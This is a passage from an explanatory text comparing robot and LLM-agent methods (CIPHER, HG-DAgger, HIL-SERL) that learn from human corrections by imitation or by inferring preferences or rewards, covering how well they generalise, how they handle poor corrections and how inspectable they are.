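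The remaining option is to infer the preference behind the edit. *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024) proposes a framework for this, PRELUDE, and a method, CIPHER. After an edit, CIPHER prompts a language model to describe a preference that would explain the changes, such as "short emails without pleasantries". For a new request, it finds the most similar earlier requests, combines the preferences inferred from them and adds the result to the prompt, without changing the model's weights.

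The researchers tested CIPHER on summarising documents and writing emails. GPT-4 played the user and edited each draft to fit a hidden preference, which depended on the kind of document. They measured the *edit distance*, the amount of text the user had to change. CIPHER led to less editing than a method that retrieved earlier edits and showed them to the model as examples, and less than methods that inferred a single preference for every kind of document.

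This experiment comes close to a direct comparison between imitating corrections and inferring the preferences behind them, and inference did better. However, the simulated user's preferences were short written descriptions, the same form as CIPHER's guesses. Examples might work better for a real user who can't describe what they like about a sentence.

### When the situation changes

Inferring a reward is most useful when new circumstances change the right action but not the goal. Suppose someone puts a tall box in the cup's path. A robot whose reward favours keeping the cup low and penalises collisions can plan a route around the box and then lower the cup again. A policy that has copied corrections on an empty table has no recorded action to copy here, so its behaviour depends on how its network generalises.

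Policies trained without an inferred reward can cope with some changes. Robots trained with HIL-SERL inserted memory into a moving motherboard and picked up a part again after someone forced the gripper open. Physical Intelligence's robot folded unfamiliar clothes in a new home for more than two hours without interruption. But each robot still had the goal it was trained for. A policy that makes espresso doesn't contain a separate description of good coffee that a planner could use with a different machine.

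A reward is also only useful with a planner, which requires a model of how the world responds. Such a model is fairly easy to write for an arm carrying a cup but very hard for one handling a shirt. Even with a good planner, the inferred reward may be wrong once the dynamics change, as Skalse and Abate showed.

No robot experiment seems to have compared copying a set of corrections with inferring a reward from the same set. The robot studies in this section compare their methods with imitation and with other kinds of reinforcement learning, as does *ReF-HIL* (2026), which tests HG-DAgger, HIL-SERL and SiLRI on five real tasks. The claim that inferred rewards generalise better than copied corrections therefore rests mainly on the argument about planning.

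### When the corrections are poor

HG-DAgger has nothing to check corrections against, so it copies people's systematic errors. A learner that infers a reward can allow for these errors if its model of human behavior includes them, but a wrong model leads to new mistakes.

HIL-SERL and Q-OIL check corrections against the outcome of the task. Luo, Xu and colleagues argue that the advantage of this approach over DAgger tends to grow as corrections get worse. It is probably the best approach available for plugging in a cable, because it is easy to tell whether the connection works, and the answer doesn't depend on who is watching.

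However, the success signal exists only because people already know what success is. In HIL-SERL, they choose the examples that train the classifier, and in Physical Intelligence's system, they label every attempt. Nobody can train a general classifier for the right height to carry a particular person's coffee, because the robot still has to learn that height from the person. The person could label finished runs as good or bad, but those labels are also feedback that the robot has to interpret. A separate task reward therefore can't replace inference from what the person does when the goal is unknown.

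### Checking what the robot has learned

A reward with a few named weights is easy to inspect. After the push that accidentally tilted the cup, anyone who read the weights could see that the reward now favoured tilting and set the tilt weight to zero before the robot spilled anything. If the robot had instead learned a policy by imitating that push, the mistake would be spread across the network's parameters, and an engineer would probably find it only by watching the robot tilt a cup.

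Some direct methods give partial information about what they have learned. HG-DAgger trains several networks and measures how much their output actions differ. It records this difference whenever the driver takes over, and uses the later records to set a danger threshold. In simulation, cars that started in situations above the threshold had about 12 times as many collisions per metre as those that started below it. The threshold helps an engineer predict where a policy will fail, but doesn't identify the policy's goal. Physical Intelligence's value network can mark the moment in a video when progress stalls, but it measures progress towards the labelled goal, not whether a person likes how the robot gets there.

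Many recent methods represent the inferred reward with a neural network, which is no easier to read than a policy. CIPHER's written preferences are an exception, because a user can read "short emails without pleasantries" and change it to "short emails to colleagues". The description might still be wrong about why the user edited the draft, but the user can correct it without waiting for another bad email.
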